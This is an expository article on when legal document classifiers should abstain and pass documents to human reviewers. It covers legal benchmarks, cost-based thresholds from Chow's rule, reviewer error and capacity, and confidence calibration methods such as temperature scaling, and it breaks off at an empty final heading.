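# Abstention in legal document classification: calibration, rejection rates and the cost of legal errors

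## Legal document classifiers and the option to abstain

A legal document classifier is a program that assigns labels to legal texts. The text can be a whole judgment, a contract clause or a single sentence, and the labels come from a fixed list, such as the articles of a human rights treaty. Some classifiers also have a reject option, which lets them abstain by leaving a document unlabelled and passing it on, usually to a person. A classifier abstains when its confidence score, a number that expresses how strongly it favours its answer, falls below a chosen threshold.

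Wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions can have very different consequences in law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives the example of software that matches citations to legal rules. A wrong match can reach a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer. Research on legal classifiers has nevertheless concentrated on raising accuracy, mostly with programs that answer every time.

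### The main case-law tasks

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combines seven English-language datasets so that researchers can compare language models on the same legal tasks. One dataset comes from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. From the paragraphs that set out the facts of a case, the classifier predicts which Convention articles the Court found the state to have violated (Task A) or which ones the applicant alleged it had violated (Task B). In one example, an association published a book on the Basque Country in 1987. The French Ministry of the Interior banned the book the following year, and border police then turned back more than two thousand copies. The labels are the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression.

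An ECtHR case can have several labels or none. In Task A, 11.5% of the cases have no article attached, for example because the Court found no violation. A classifier that returns an empty set of labels is making a prediction, not abstaining.

Classifying opinions of the Supreme Court of the United States (SCOTUS) is a simpler task, in which each opinion belongs to exactly one of 14 issue areas. In *Champlin Refining Co. v. United States* (1946), for example, a company objected to a federal order to hand over inventories and maps of its pipeline property. The correct label for this opinion is "Economic Activity".

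CaseHOLD is a dataset about holdings, the legal rules that courts lay down in deciding cases and that later litigants can rely on. American judges often follow a citation with a short parenthesis that begins "holding that". In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) cut these parentheses out of court opinions and turned the passages into 53,137 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The wrong options are real holdings from other citations. The researchers chose those closest in wording to the right one, but capped the similarity to exclude options that nobody could tell apart. In one question, the passage is an argument that possessing a firebomb is a violent crime, with a citation to *United States v. Newman*. The right option is that possession of a pipe bomb is a crime of violence, and the wrong ones are about bank robbery, sexual assault and a felon's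 possession of a firearm. A law student answered 94% of a pilot version correctly. In the dataset as published, the right holding is always among the five options.

Lawyers also need to know whether a precedent is still good law. In the Overruling task, a classifier decides whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision. The legal research company Casetext supplied the task's 2,400 sentences. A sentence in which a court "disapproves" the decisions of another district counts as overruling, but one about a syringe found in a car search does not. The task is fairly easy because judges tend to use explicit words when they overrule a decision.

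| Task | Output | Size | How researchers split the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR | Any number of 10 articles | 9,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test cases | By date: 2001–2016, 2016–2017, 2017–2019 |
| SCOTUS | One of 14 issue areas | 5,000 training, 1,400 development and 1,400 test opinions | By date: 1946–1982, 1982–1991, 1991–2016 |
| CaseHOLD | One of five holdings | 45,000 training, 3,900 development and 3,900 test questions in LexGLUE | Not by date, since the data lack dates |
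| Overruling | Yes or no | 2,400 sentences | Ten rotating test portions |

The split by date makes the test more realistic, because a classifier in use classifies cases later than those it was trained on. It also makes the test harder. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, note that performance is worse on later judgments and suggest that changes in society or in the interpretation of the law may be the reason.

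### How a language model produces a probability

Most of the classifiers in this literature are based on BERT, a language model from Google. Google pretrained BERT by hiding words in a large body of general text and training the model to fill them in. Legal text has its own vocabulary, so several groups have pretrained similar models on it. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) compared three strategies: using BERT as it stands, continuing its pretraining on legal text, and pretraining a new model on legal text from scratch. They trained their models on legislation, contracts and court cases, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR).

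Zheng and colleagues used only American case law, about 3.4 million decisions. They also called their models Legal-BERT, and later researchers renamed the version with its own legal vocabulary CaseLawBERT. A third family, LexLM, was trained on a more varied corpus, LeXFiles. According to the survey *Exploring the Nexus of Large Language Models and Legal Systems* (2024), LeXFiles contains over 19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of legislation, case law and contracts from six English-language legal systems.

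A pretrained model does not yet classify anything. Researchers add a final layer with one output per label and then fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on documents with known labels. The final layer produces a raw score z for each label, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Where exactly one label is right, as with SCOTUS issue areas, the function is the softmax, which makes the probabilities of all labels add up to one:

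p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Where several labels can be right, as with ECtHR articles, each label gets its own probability between zero and one through the sigmoid function:

p(label k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

For CaseHOLD, the model scores the passage together with each of the five holdings in turn, and a softmax runs over the five scores.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, but a judgment often runs to thousands of words. The usual remedy is to encode each paragraph separately and combine the results with a small second network. The LexGLUE experiments used this method to process up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each per judgment.

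The best of these models still made many mistakes. Chalkidis and colleagues report in LexGLUE that the strongest one labelled about 77% of the SCOTUS test opinions correctly, and that the top score on CaseHOLD was about 75%.

Since then, much of the field has moved from fine-tuned models to prompted general-purpose large language models. An early test, *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023), turned LexGLUE items into instructions that listed the possible labels. More recently, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, had models write out their reasoning on ECtHR, SCOTUS and CaseHOLD items, name the legal authority they relied on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format.

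Abstaining below a confidence threshold requires a probability, which a model's written answer does not include. A user can ask the model to state its confidence or, if the provider exposes them, read the probabilities it assigns to the option letters before it writes one. Neither step is needed with decision models, which are built on large language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Demir tested four decision models and six text-generating models on the same CaseHOLD questions. The best decision model scored 88.1% and the best text-generating model 88.2%. Both scores are a clear improvement on the 2021 results, but still leave about one answer in eight wrong.

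### The selective classifier

Researchers describe a classifier that may abstain as a pair of functions. The predictor f maps a document x to a label, as any classifier does. The rule g accepts or rejects that prediction. Together they form a selective classifier h:

h(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and h(x) = "no label" if g(x) = 0

In practice, g nearly always compares a confidence score s(x) with a threshold γ, so g(x) = 1 when s(x) ≥ γ and 0 otherwise. The simplest choice for s(x) is the probability of the top label.

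Three quantities describe how such a classifier behaves on n documents with true labels y. Coverage is the share of documents that receive a label:

C = (1/n) Σ g(x_i)

The rejection rate is the share that do not:

rejection rate = 1 − C

Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions, where ℓ equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one:

R = Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) g(x_i) / Σ g(x_i)

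Suppose a classifier would mislabel 150 of 1,000 opinions if it had to answer every time. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts 700 predictions, and 35 of those are wrong. Coverage is 70%, the rejection rate is 30% and selective risk is 5%, down from an error rate of 15%. The other 300 opinions go to a person, who finds 115 wrong predictions and 185 correct ones.

Coverage and selective risk each mean little without the other, because a classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting every document. Lowering the confidence threshold never reduces coverage, and it usually raises selective risk as long as wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones.

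When a document can have several labels, a classifier can answer on some and abstain on others. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) apply this to ECtHR cases by treating each article as a separate yes-or-no question with its own threshold. A probability of 0.03 for freedom of expression counts as a confident "no", because the probability of "no" is 0.97. The researchers compute coverage and risk for each article, then average the results.

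### From Chow's rule to legal text

The option to abstain is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied it for pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, assuming that the system's designer knows the underlying probabilities exactly. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, which assigns a cost to abstentions as well as errors and minimizes the expected total.

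Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities from data. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what can be guaranteed in that situation. They adopted the term "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They showed that zero risk is achievable if some rule in a known, finite set of candidates labels every case correctly. The classifier keeps all the candidates that fit the training data and abstains whenever they disagree about a new case. Its accepted predictions are then never wrong, and the upper bound on its rejection rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows. With infinitely many candidates, this bound can fail. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which any method that ensures zero risk must reject everything.

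Legal labels fit the assumption of a perfect rule poorly, because judges of the same court can disagree on the same facts. Legal classification can therefore use this work's vocabulary and trade-off more than its guarantee. Later researchers have also moved beyond setting a threshold on an existing score. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) distinguish methods that train a separate rejection function from methods that add "reject" as an extra label, and they treat deferral to a human as closely related to both. They warn that simple thresholds may fail when a model's probabilities do not match its actual accuracy.

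Researchers studied selective prediction in other fields before they applied it to law. Santosh and colleagues describe their 2024 study as, to their knowledge, the first systematic exploration of selective prediction in legal language processing. They tested all 80 combinations of five pretrained models, four training methods and four ways of computing confidence on three versions of the ECtHR task: alleged articles, violated articles, and violated articles with the allegations supplied as input. They used LexGLUE's cases and its split by date, but included 14 articles instead of LexGLUE's 10.

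### Classifying decided cases and forecasting new ones

Many papers call the ECtHR task "legal judgment prediction". Santosh and colleagues prefer "case outcome classification", because the facts come from the judgment itself and the court often does not finalise them until it knows the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that facts emerge during litigation, as each side answers the other's account, witnesses change their evidence, and the court settles what is in dispute. The judge then writes up the facts that bear on the legal rules at issue. The resulting text may still reflect the decision after researchers remove the verdict. Splitting the data by date does not solve this problem, because the facts of the later test cases also come from finished judgments.

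Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (about 7%) used data suitable for the purpose. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) had already proposed reserving the word "forecasting" for work that uses information from before the decision.

For some applications, the ECtHR publishes a summary of the facts and its questions to the government, often years before it rules. Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on these early summaries and on the facts in the final judgments, using the same set of cases, to classify whether the Court found any violation. Medvedeva and McBride report that the best model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.92 on the judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries. The early summaries also gave the models less information,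 because they contain the applicant's version of events but not the state's, so hindsight in the wording of the judgments may not explain the whole gap.

This limits what the ECtHR results can show about abstention. A selective risk of 5% on judgment text measures how well a classifier sorts decided cases, which is useful for building an index or studying a court's record, but it doesn't estimate the error rate for a lawyer who enters a client's story before the hearing. A threshold set on judgments also can't be safely reused on text written before the hearing, because confidence scores may behave differently there. The problem is smaller for issue areas, holdings and overruling sentences, because users usually ask about opinions that a court has already published.

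## When a wrong label costs more than a review

The argument for letting a legal classifier abstain depends on four premises: a wrong label costs more than a review, the classifier is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, reviewers label the rejected documents more accurately than the classifier would, and there are enough reviewers to do the work in time. Each premise holds for some legal tasks but not others.

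### What a wrong label can lead to

In American civil litigation, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, but it may withhold privileged ones, such as letters between a client and a lawyer about the case. A classifier that labels a privileged email as ordinary can cause it to be handed to the opponent. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves the privilege after a disclosure in a federal proceeding if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A party that fails one of these conditions can lose the privilege, and even a party that meets them all may have to argue that in court after the opponent has read the email.

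In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani give illustrative figures for the costs of privilege review and wrongful disclosure. Reviewing one document costs about $5. If a wrongful disclosure has a 2% chance of leading to a $100,000 settlement, it costs $2,000 on average, as much as 400 reviews.

The cost of mistakes about overruled precedents is harder to estimate. Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law by using a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated it. If the citator labels an overruled decision as good law, a lawyer may build an argument on a rule that no longer exists. Recognising an overruling in a single sentence is fairly easy for a model, but identifying which decision was overruled is much harder. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), the best model, Gemini Pro, correctly named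 the overruled case in 73% of 236 items, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. Some of the wrong answers were cases that the text only mentioned.

The best-documented mistake is citing an authority for something it does not hold. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker by the scholar Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. According to Demir, the total was 2,203 by 19 October, and in 933 of those cases a party had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

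The consequences vary a good deal. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and Charlotin also records seven misrepresentations of case law. The judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the citations after the court questioned them. In *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists four misrepresented authorities, one invented authority and a referral to the bar. An Israeli court simply denied a self-represented litigant's motion, which by Charlotin's count contained one false quotation and one misrepresented case.

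Text generators, not classifiers, made these mistakes, so the cases show what a wrong citation can cost once it reaches a court but not how often a classifier would produce one. They also don't give an average cost, because the tracker includes only errors that a court noticed.

Filing and routing errors can be just as serious. A defendant in a US federal court normally has 21 days to answer a complaint and risks a default judgment by not answering. If a company's mail classifier labels the complaint as routine correspondence, the deadline can pass before anyone reads it. A court's classifier could send an urgent application to the wrong office, where it would wait until a clerk noticed the mistake.

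Many wrong labels do little harm, however. One opinion filed under the wrong issue area hardly affects a study of thousands, and a later check may catch the mistake before anyone relies on it. This is a good objection to abstention as a general policy, but a weaker one where a wrong label costs much more than a review.

### Chow's rule

Let a review cost 1, and let a wrong accepted label cost k, so that k is the price of an error measured in reviews. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the classifier's label is correct, accepting it has an expected cost of k(1 − p), while a review costs 1. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

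k(1 − p) ≤ 1, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − 1/k

Chow's rule is to take the cheaper option for each document, which gives the lowest total cost because the costs of separate documents add up. Mao and colleagues write it with an error costing 1 and an abstention costing c, which makes c equal to 1/k. They also allow c to differ between documents, which suits legal work, since a long judgment takes longer to review than a single sentence.

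If a wrong label costs as much as 10 reviews (k = 10), the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 98% at k = 50 and to 99.75% in the privilege example, where k = 400. If k is 1 or less, a wrong label costs no more than a review, so the classifier should always answer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 opinions, a threshold of 0.8 cut the errors from 150 to 35 but required 300 reviews, or about 2.6 for each error prevented. Abstention at this threshold therefore saves money only if k is above 2.6. At k = 10, always answering costs as much as 1,500 reviews, while abstaining costs as much as 650.

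### A separate threshold for each label

So far k has been the same whichever way the classifier is wrong. In privilege review, the two possible mistakes have different consequences: disclosing a privileged document exposes a confidence, while withholding an ordinary one may provoke a challenge from the other side. Each label then needs its own threshold:

accept "ordinary" if P(privileged) × cost of wrongful disclosure ≤ cost of review

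accept "privileged" if P(ordinary) × cost of wrongful withholding ≤ cost of review

In *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) asked two lawyers and a technical expert to estimate these costs. Each had a real case in mind, and all three estimated that a privilege review costs $5. The thresholds in the table come from their estimates and apply to documents already known to be relevant.

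| Expert's case | Cost of disclosing a privileged document | Cost of withholding an ordinary document | Confidence needed for "ordinary" | Confidence needed for "privileged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $150 | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| 2 | $100 | $10 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | $1,000 | $1 | 99.9% | None |

In the second case, a single threshold of 0.95 would send a lawyer many documents that the party could withhold more cheaply without review. In the third case, withholding an ordinary document costs $1 and reviewing it costs $5, so the cheapest policy is to review nothing for privilege and withhold every document with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being privileged. The experts were free to think of different lawsuits, so the gaps between their figures may not reflect disagreement.

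Separate thresholds also help when one label is much more common than the other. In the ECtHR test set, the Court found at least one violation in 89.8% of cases. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, set separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation" on these cases. A single threshold would mostly reflect how the classifier behaves on the common label.

Precedent treatment involves more than two labels, and some confusions are much worse than others. Demir and Canbaz (2025), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested language models on 239 citations in which a later court decision treats an earlier one. They grouped 16 kinds of treatment into five categories and ranked these by severity:

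| Severity | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Invalidated | The later court overrules the decision |
| 4 | Criticized or questioned | It disagrees with the decision |
| 3 | Limited or distinguished | It finds that the decision does not fit the new facts |
| 2 | Conflict noted | It lists the decision among conflicting authorities |
| 1 | Neutral | It cites the decision without negative comment |

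Demir and Canbaz then calculated an Average Severity Error for each model. They do not give the formula, but it appears to be the average distance on this scale between the predicted and correct categories. Labelling an overruled decision as neutral would count as 4, and as criticized would count as 1.

On the detailed labels, the best model depends on the measure. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 67.7% against 64.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini had the lower severity error, 0.38 against 0.43. On the five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash led on both measures, with 79.1% accuracy and a severity error of 0.39, but it still missed 9 of the 30 invalidated precedents.

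The scale still only roughly approximates the cost of an error, because it treats every step as equal and plain distance ignores direction. A lawyer who sees a false "overruled" label loses some time reading the later case, whereas a false "neutral" label can lead a lawyer to cite a precedent that is no longer good law. A threshold based on costs would therefore require much more confidence for "neutral" than for "invalidated". Because the models in this test had to choose a label every time, the results cannot show how many of the severe errors abstention would have caught.

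### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule needs the true probability that a label is correct, but a classifier supplies only an estimate. Suppose its confidence is 95% for a group of documents, but it labels 80% of them correctly. If a wrong label costs as much as ten reviews (k = 10), the rule accepts every label, at an expected cost of two reviews per document. All of these documents should have gone to a person, which would have cost one review each.

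Higher confidence can also mean lower accuracy. Saka tested Dempster–Shafer fusion, which combines the evidence from the separate paragraphs of a case. Its answers were right less often than chance on the cases where its confidence was highest. Abstaining on low-confidence predictions would then send the better ones for review and let the worse ones through.

Users can test for this problem with a method Oard and colleagues suggest, which is to check a small sample of high-, medium- and low-confidence decisions by hand and use the measured error rates in place of the classifier's own figures. This corrects scores that are too high or too low, but not scores that are unrelated to errors, and the measured rates may not hold for documents unlike those in the sample. Mao and colleagues add that thresholds on a confidence score can be suboptimal whenever the classifier is not the best possible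 one, which is a reason to train a separate rejection rule.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes cost as much as the classifier's if they reach the same court filing. If the reviewer errs at rate e, a review costs 1 for the work plus an expected ke for the errors. Accepting the classifier's label is then cheaper when

k(1 − p) ≤ 1 + ke, which is the same as 1 − p ≤ 1/k + e

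With k = 10 and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, the classifier may answer when its probability of error is at most 0.10 + 0.05, so the confidence threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. As k grows, the threshold approaches 1 − e, the reviewer's own accuracy, because there is no reason to pass a document to someone more likely to get it wrong, however expensive an error is.

The table returns to the 1,000 opinions, with costs measured in reviews and a reviewer who errs on 5% of them.

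| k | Always answer | Abstain below 0.8 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 2,800 | 3,500 |

At k = 10, reviewing everything costs as much as reviewing nothing, because the 50 errors the reviewer leaves add 500 to the total. With a perfect reviewer and k = 50, reviewing everything would cost 1,000, less than half the 2,050 cost of abstaining at this threshold.

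There is good reason to doubt that reviewers are nearly perfect. Commercial citators employ legal editors, but Demir and Canbaz cite two studies, from 2000 and 2018, which found that these services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. In Demir and Canbaz's own test, 10 of the 239 citations are neutral ones that a citator had wrongly flagged as negative. Experts can also reasonably disagree, and 46 of the citations have more than one acceptable label even though the dataset leaves out those marked as ambiguous. People in general do badly on some tasks, and even legal experts do little better than chance at classifying the outcome of a class action from the complaint.

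The threshold depends on the reviewer's error rate on rejected documents, which are probably harder than average. A reviewer who errs on 5% of all documents might err on 20% of rejected ones, which would lower the threshold to 0.70 at k = 10.

A reviewer can often use information the classifier never had. A lawyer can open the cited decision, look up its later history or ask a colleague. Demir and Canbaz found instances where the decisive information was in a footnote attached to the citing sentence, which a classifier given only the sentence would miss. With this extra information, a reviewer can be more accurate than the classifier on the documents where it was unsure.

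*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* tests how often reviewers can be wrong before abstention stops saving money. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) simulated reviewers on 15 datasets from fields such as credit, fraud detection and medicine, and set the cost of a missed rare case at ten times that of a false alarm. Passing uncertain cases to people saved money as long as the reviewers got fewer than 18% of them wrong. None of the data are legal, so the 18% figure doesn't carry over to courts or law firms, but the result suggests that reviewers can be worth consulting even if they are well short of perfect.

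### Limited reviewers and the cost of waiting

A threshold from Chow's rule takes no account of how many people are available. Singh and colleagues treat the reviewers as a queue, which stays stable only if documents join it more slowly than the reviewers can clear them:

documents per day × rejection rate < number of reviewers × reviews per person per day

A court that receives 2,000 filings a day and rejects 30% of the labels needs 600 reviews a day. If it has five clerks who can each do 100, the backlog grows by 100 filings a day. The lowest-cost method in the main comparison by Singh and colleagues abstained on 72% of cases on average, which few offices could handle. They also warn that tired reviewers make more mistakes, so a high rejection rate can raise e as well as the waiting time. Saka calls a tool that escalates everything "worse than useless" because its users pay for the model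 and still do all the work.

An office with limited review capacity can still use abstention, but it has reason to choose its reviews carefully. The 2018 method of Oard and colleagues ranks documents by how much a review is expected to save, and reviewers work down from the top. If the budget runs out early, they have already done the most useful reviews. The office can then lower the threshold and accept more errors, hire more reviewers, or let the remaining documents wait.

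Waiting has a cost of its own, and the person who bears it is often neither the reviewer nor the owner of the classifier. A tenant may be waiting for a court to route an application to stop an eviction. If the delay costs the equivalent of d reviews, the rule becomes

accept when 1 − p ≤ (1 + d)/k + e

With k = 10, e = 0.05 and d = 1, the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.75. But a wrong label can cause a longer delay than a review would. A misrouted application waits in the wrong office and then again in the right one, and that extra time belongs in k. Urgency therefore does not always justify a lower threshold, and it may be better to review urgent documents before others.

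### Who should choose k

Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and uses the values 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations. Demir's k also differs slightly from the k in Chow's rule, because Demir assigns a cost only to reviews of questions whose correct holding was among the options. Here every review has a cost of 1, whatever the reviewer finds.

Cost estimates from first principles are sensitive to their assumptions. Oard and colleagues assume a 2% chance that a wrongful disclosure leads to a settlement in one example and a 0.05% chance in another. For a $100,000 settlement and a $5 review, k, the ratio of the expected cost of an error to the cost of a review, is 400 under the first assumption and 10 under the second, which moves the threshold from 0.9975 to 0.90. They recommend repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see which documents cross the threshold.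 They also suggest reviewing slightly more documents than the calculation indicates, since early cost estimates tend to be too low.

Demir argues that in legal research, the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the trade-off, not the vendor. The stakes differ between a person drafting a first motion without a lawyer and a firm filing an appeal, and a vendor cannot know which of them is using the product. To help users choose well, Demir wants evaluations to report both citations offered where nothing fits and abstentions where a suitable authority was available. Even a very high threshold does not free a lawyer from reading the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes new state court rules requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can therefore use the confidence score to decide which cases to check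 most carefully, but still has to check all of them.

Leaving k to the user works less well when the errors harm someone else. The privilege table counts only the costs to the party that hands over the documents. It omits the opponent's loss of evidence whenever an ordinary document is withheld, which is why the third expert's figures favour withholding almost everything in doubt. The same problem arises when a public agency chooses a threshold for decisions about other people, such as the benefit claimants whom Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused of fraud. An agency that counts only its own staff time will set k too low. In litigation, the judge or the rules of procedure can correct a one-sided choice, but for an agency, the law or an outside body would have to require that k include the harm that errors and waiting cause the people affected.

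## Calibration: whether stated confidence can be taken at face value

Once someone has chosen k, Chow's rule turns it into a minimum probability of being right, such as 0.90 for k = 10. The classifier's confidence score can stand in for that probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all predictions with a confidence of 0.80, about 80% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

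P(ŷ = y | s = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true label and s the confidence score. No finite test set can show that this holds exactly, because few predictions share the same confidence. Researchers instead group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

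A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The table gives the data for such a diagram for an invented classifier that labels 730 of 1,000 documents correctly.

| Confidence bin | Documents | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
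|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of documents in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Many papers multiply ECE by 100 and would report this as 10.

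At k = 10, each label in the top bin has an expected error cost of two reviews, as in the previous section's example, although a confidence of 0.95 implies only half a review. Since this is more than the cost of reviewing the document, a person should have reviewed all 500 documents in the bin.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, and it averages over documents far from the threshold. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. The result also depends on how the bins are drawn. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, use bins with equal numbers of examples because earlier research found that these give less biased estimates. Where each label has its own threshold, as in privilege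 review, a good average can hide poor calibration on a rare label. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of each label separately.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence s and the result c, where c is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (s_i − c_i)²

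This version of the Brier score uses only the top label, while another sums over all labels. Lower scores are better. If every document in the example has its bin's average confidence, the score is 0.204. Replacing the three confidence values with the observed accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 would lower it to 0.191. The remaining 0.191 comes from uncertainty that recalibration cannot remove.

### Good calibration without good ranking

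Suppose the same classifier gave all 1,000 documents a confidence of 0.73, its overall accuracy. Its ECE would be zero, but its scores would be useless for abstention because they wouldn't show which labels were more likely to be wrong. Its Brier score would be 0.197, which is better than the original 0.204, even though the original scores contain some of that information. Choosing a classifier by ECE or Brier score alone could therefore lead to the wrong choice for abstention.

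A classifier can also be badly overconfident on its errors and still rank its predictions perfectly. Suppose it gives every right prediction a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. A threshold of 0.985 would reject all the errors and nothing else, while a threshold of 0.90 would accept every error.

How much calibration matters depends on how the office sets its threshold. If it has enough labelled documents, it can try several thresholds, count the errors among the accepted predictions and choose the threshold it prefers. It then needs scores that rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct, but their absolute values hardly matter. If it calculates the threshold from costs, it needs calibration too, especially when the cost of an error differs between documents. A lawyer who reads "90%" beside a label also needs that figure to be roughly true.

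Calibration and accuracy on accepted documents can conflict. Zollo and colleagues study systems that reject documents to improve calibration among the rest. Such a system might state a confidence of 0.70 for two groups of predictions, one right 99% of the time and the other 70%. Rejecting the first group improves calibration but lowers accuracy on the accepted documents.

### Temperature scaling

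Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much more overconfident. One likely reason is that training rewards a high probability for the correct label, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. In one image-classification run, this late phase of training cut the test error from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

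Their main remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores z by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. The developer chooses the temperature, T, on labelled documents that the model did not train on, usually by maximizing the probability the model assigns to the true labels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this search has a single best answer as long as the model makes at least one mistake on those documents. If it makes none, which can easily happen with a small sample, the search drives T towards zero and every confidence score towards 1. Developers can prevent this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

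Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which label comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property in general. With two labels, the ranking of documents also stays the same. Let d be the gap between the higher and the lower raw score. The confidence in the top label is then

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

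For any T, a larger d gives a larger s, so scaling keeps the documents in the same order of confidence. An office that always rejects the 30% of documents with the lowest confidence will therefore reject the same ones, and the risk-coverage curve, which shows selective risk at each level of coverage, does not change.

Temperature scaling does, however, change which predictions pass a fixed threshold. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, close to the 80% accuracy of the top bin in the example. Only predictions that had a confidence of at least 0.988 before scaling now pass a threshold of 0.90. An office that applies Chow's rule will therefore send more documents to a person, although scaling adds no new information about them.

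With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how documents rank by confidence. For example, suppose a model answers two CaseHOLD questions with five options each. On the first, it assigns 0.60 to the top holding and 0.10 to each of the others. On the second, it assigns 0.55 and 0.45 to two holdings and almost nothing to the rest. At T = 2, the top probabilities become about 0.38 and 0.53, so the second question now ranks above the first.

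A single temperature cannot fully correct a classifier that is overconfident on long judgments and underconfident on short ones, and Zollo and colleagues warn that it can make calibration worse for some documents. Temperature scaling also cannot repair the fused evidence scores that Saka tested, the highest of which were the least reliable. Platt scaling, an older method for two labels, multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. This can correct a bias towards one label, but it can also change the prediction. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy measured in its bin, an approach similar to the hand-checked sample that Oard and colleagues suggest.

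All these methods assume that future documents resemble the ones used for the correction. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested this on non-legal tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, for example by training models on film reviews and testing them on restaurant reviews. All five models in their main comparison were less well calibrated on the unfamiliar text. Temperature scaling reduced ECE more than the three alternatives they tried, and the reduction was larger on unfamiliar text. A court's later cases may differ from its earlier ones in ways these tests did not cover, so a temperature fitted on old judgments still needs checking on recent ones.

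### Class actions before and after scaling

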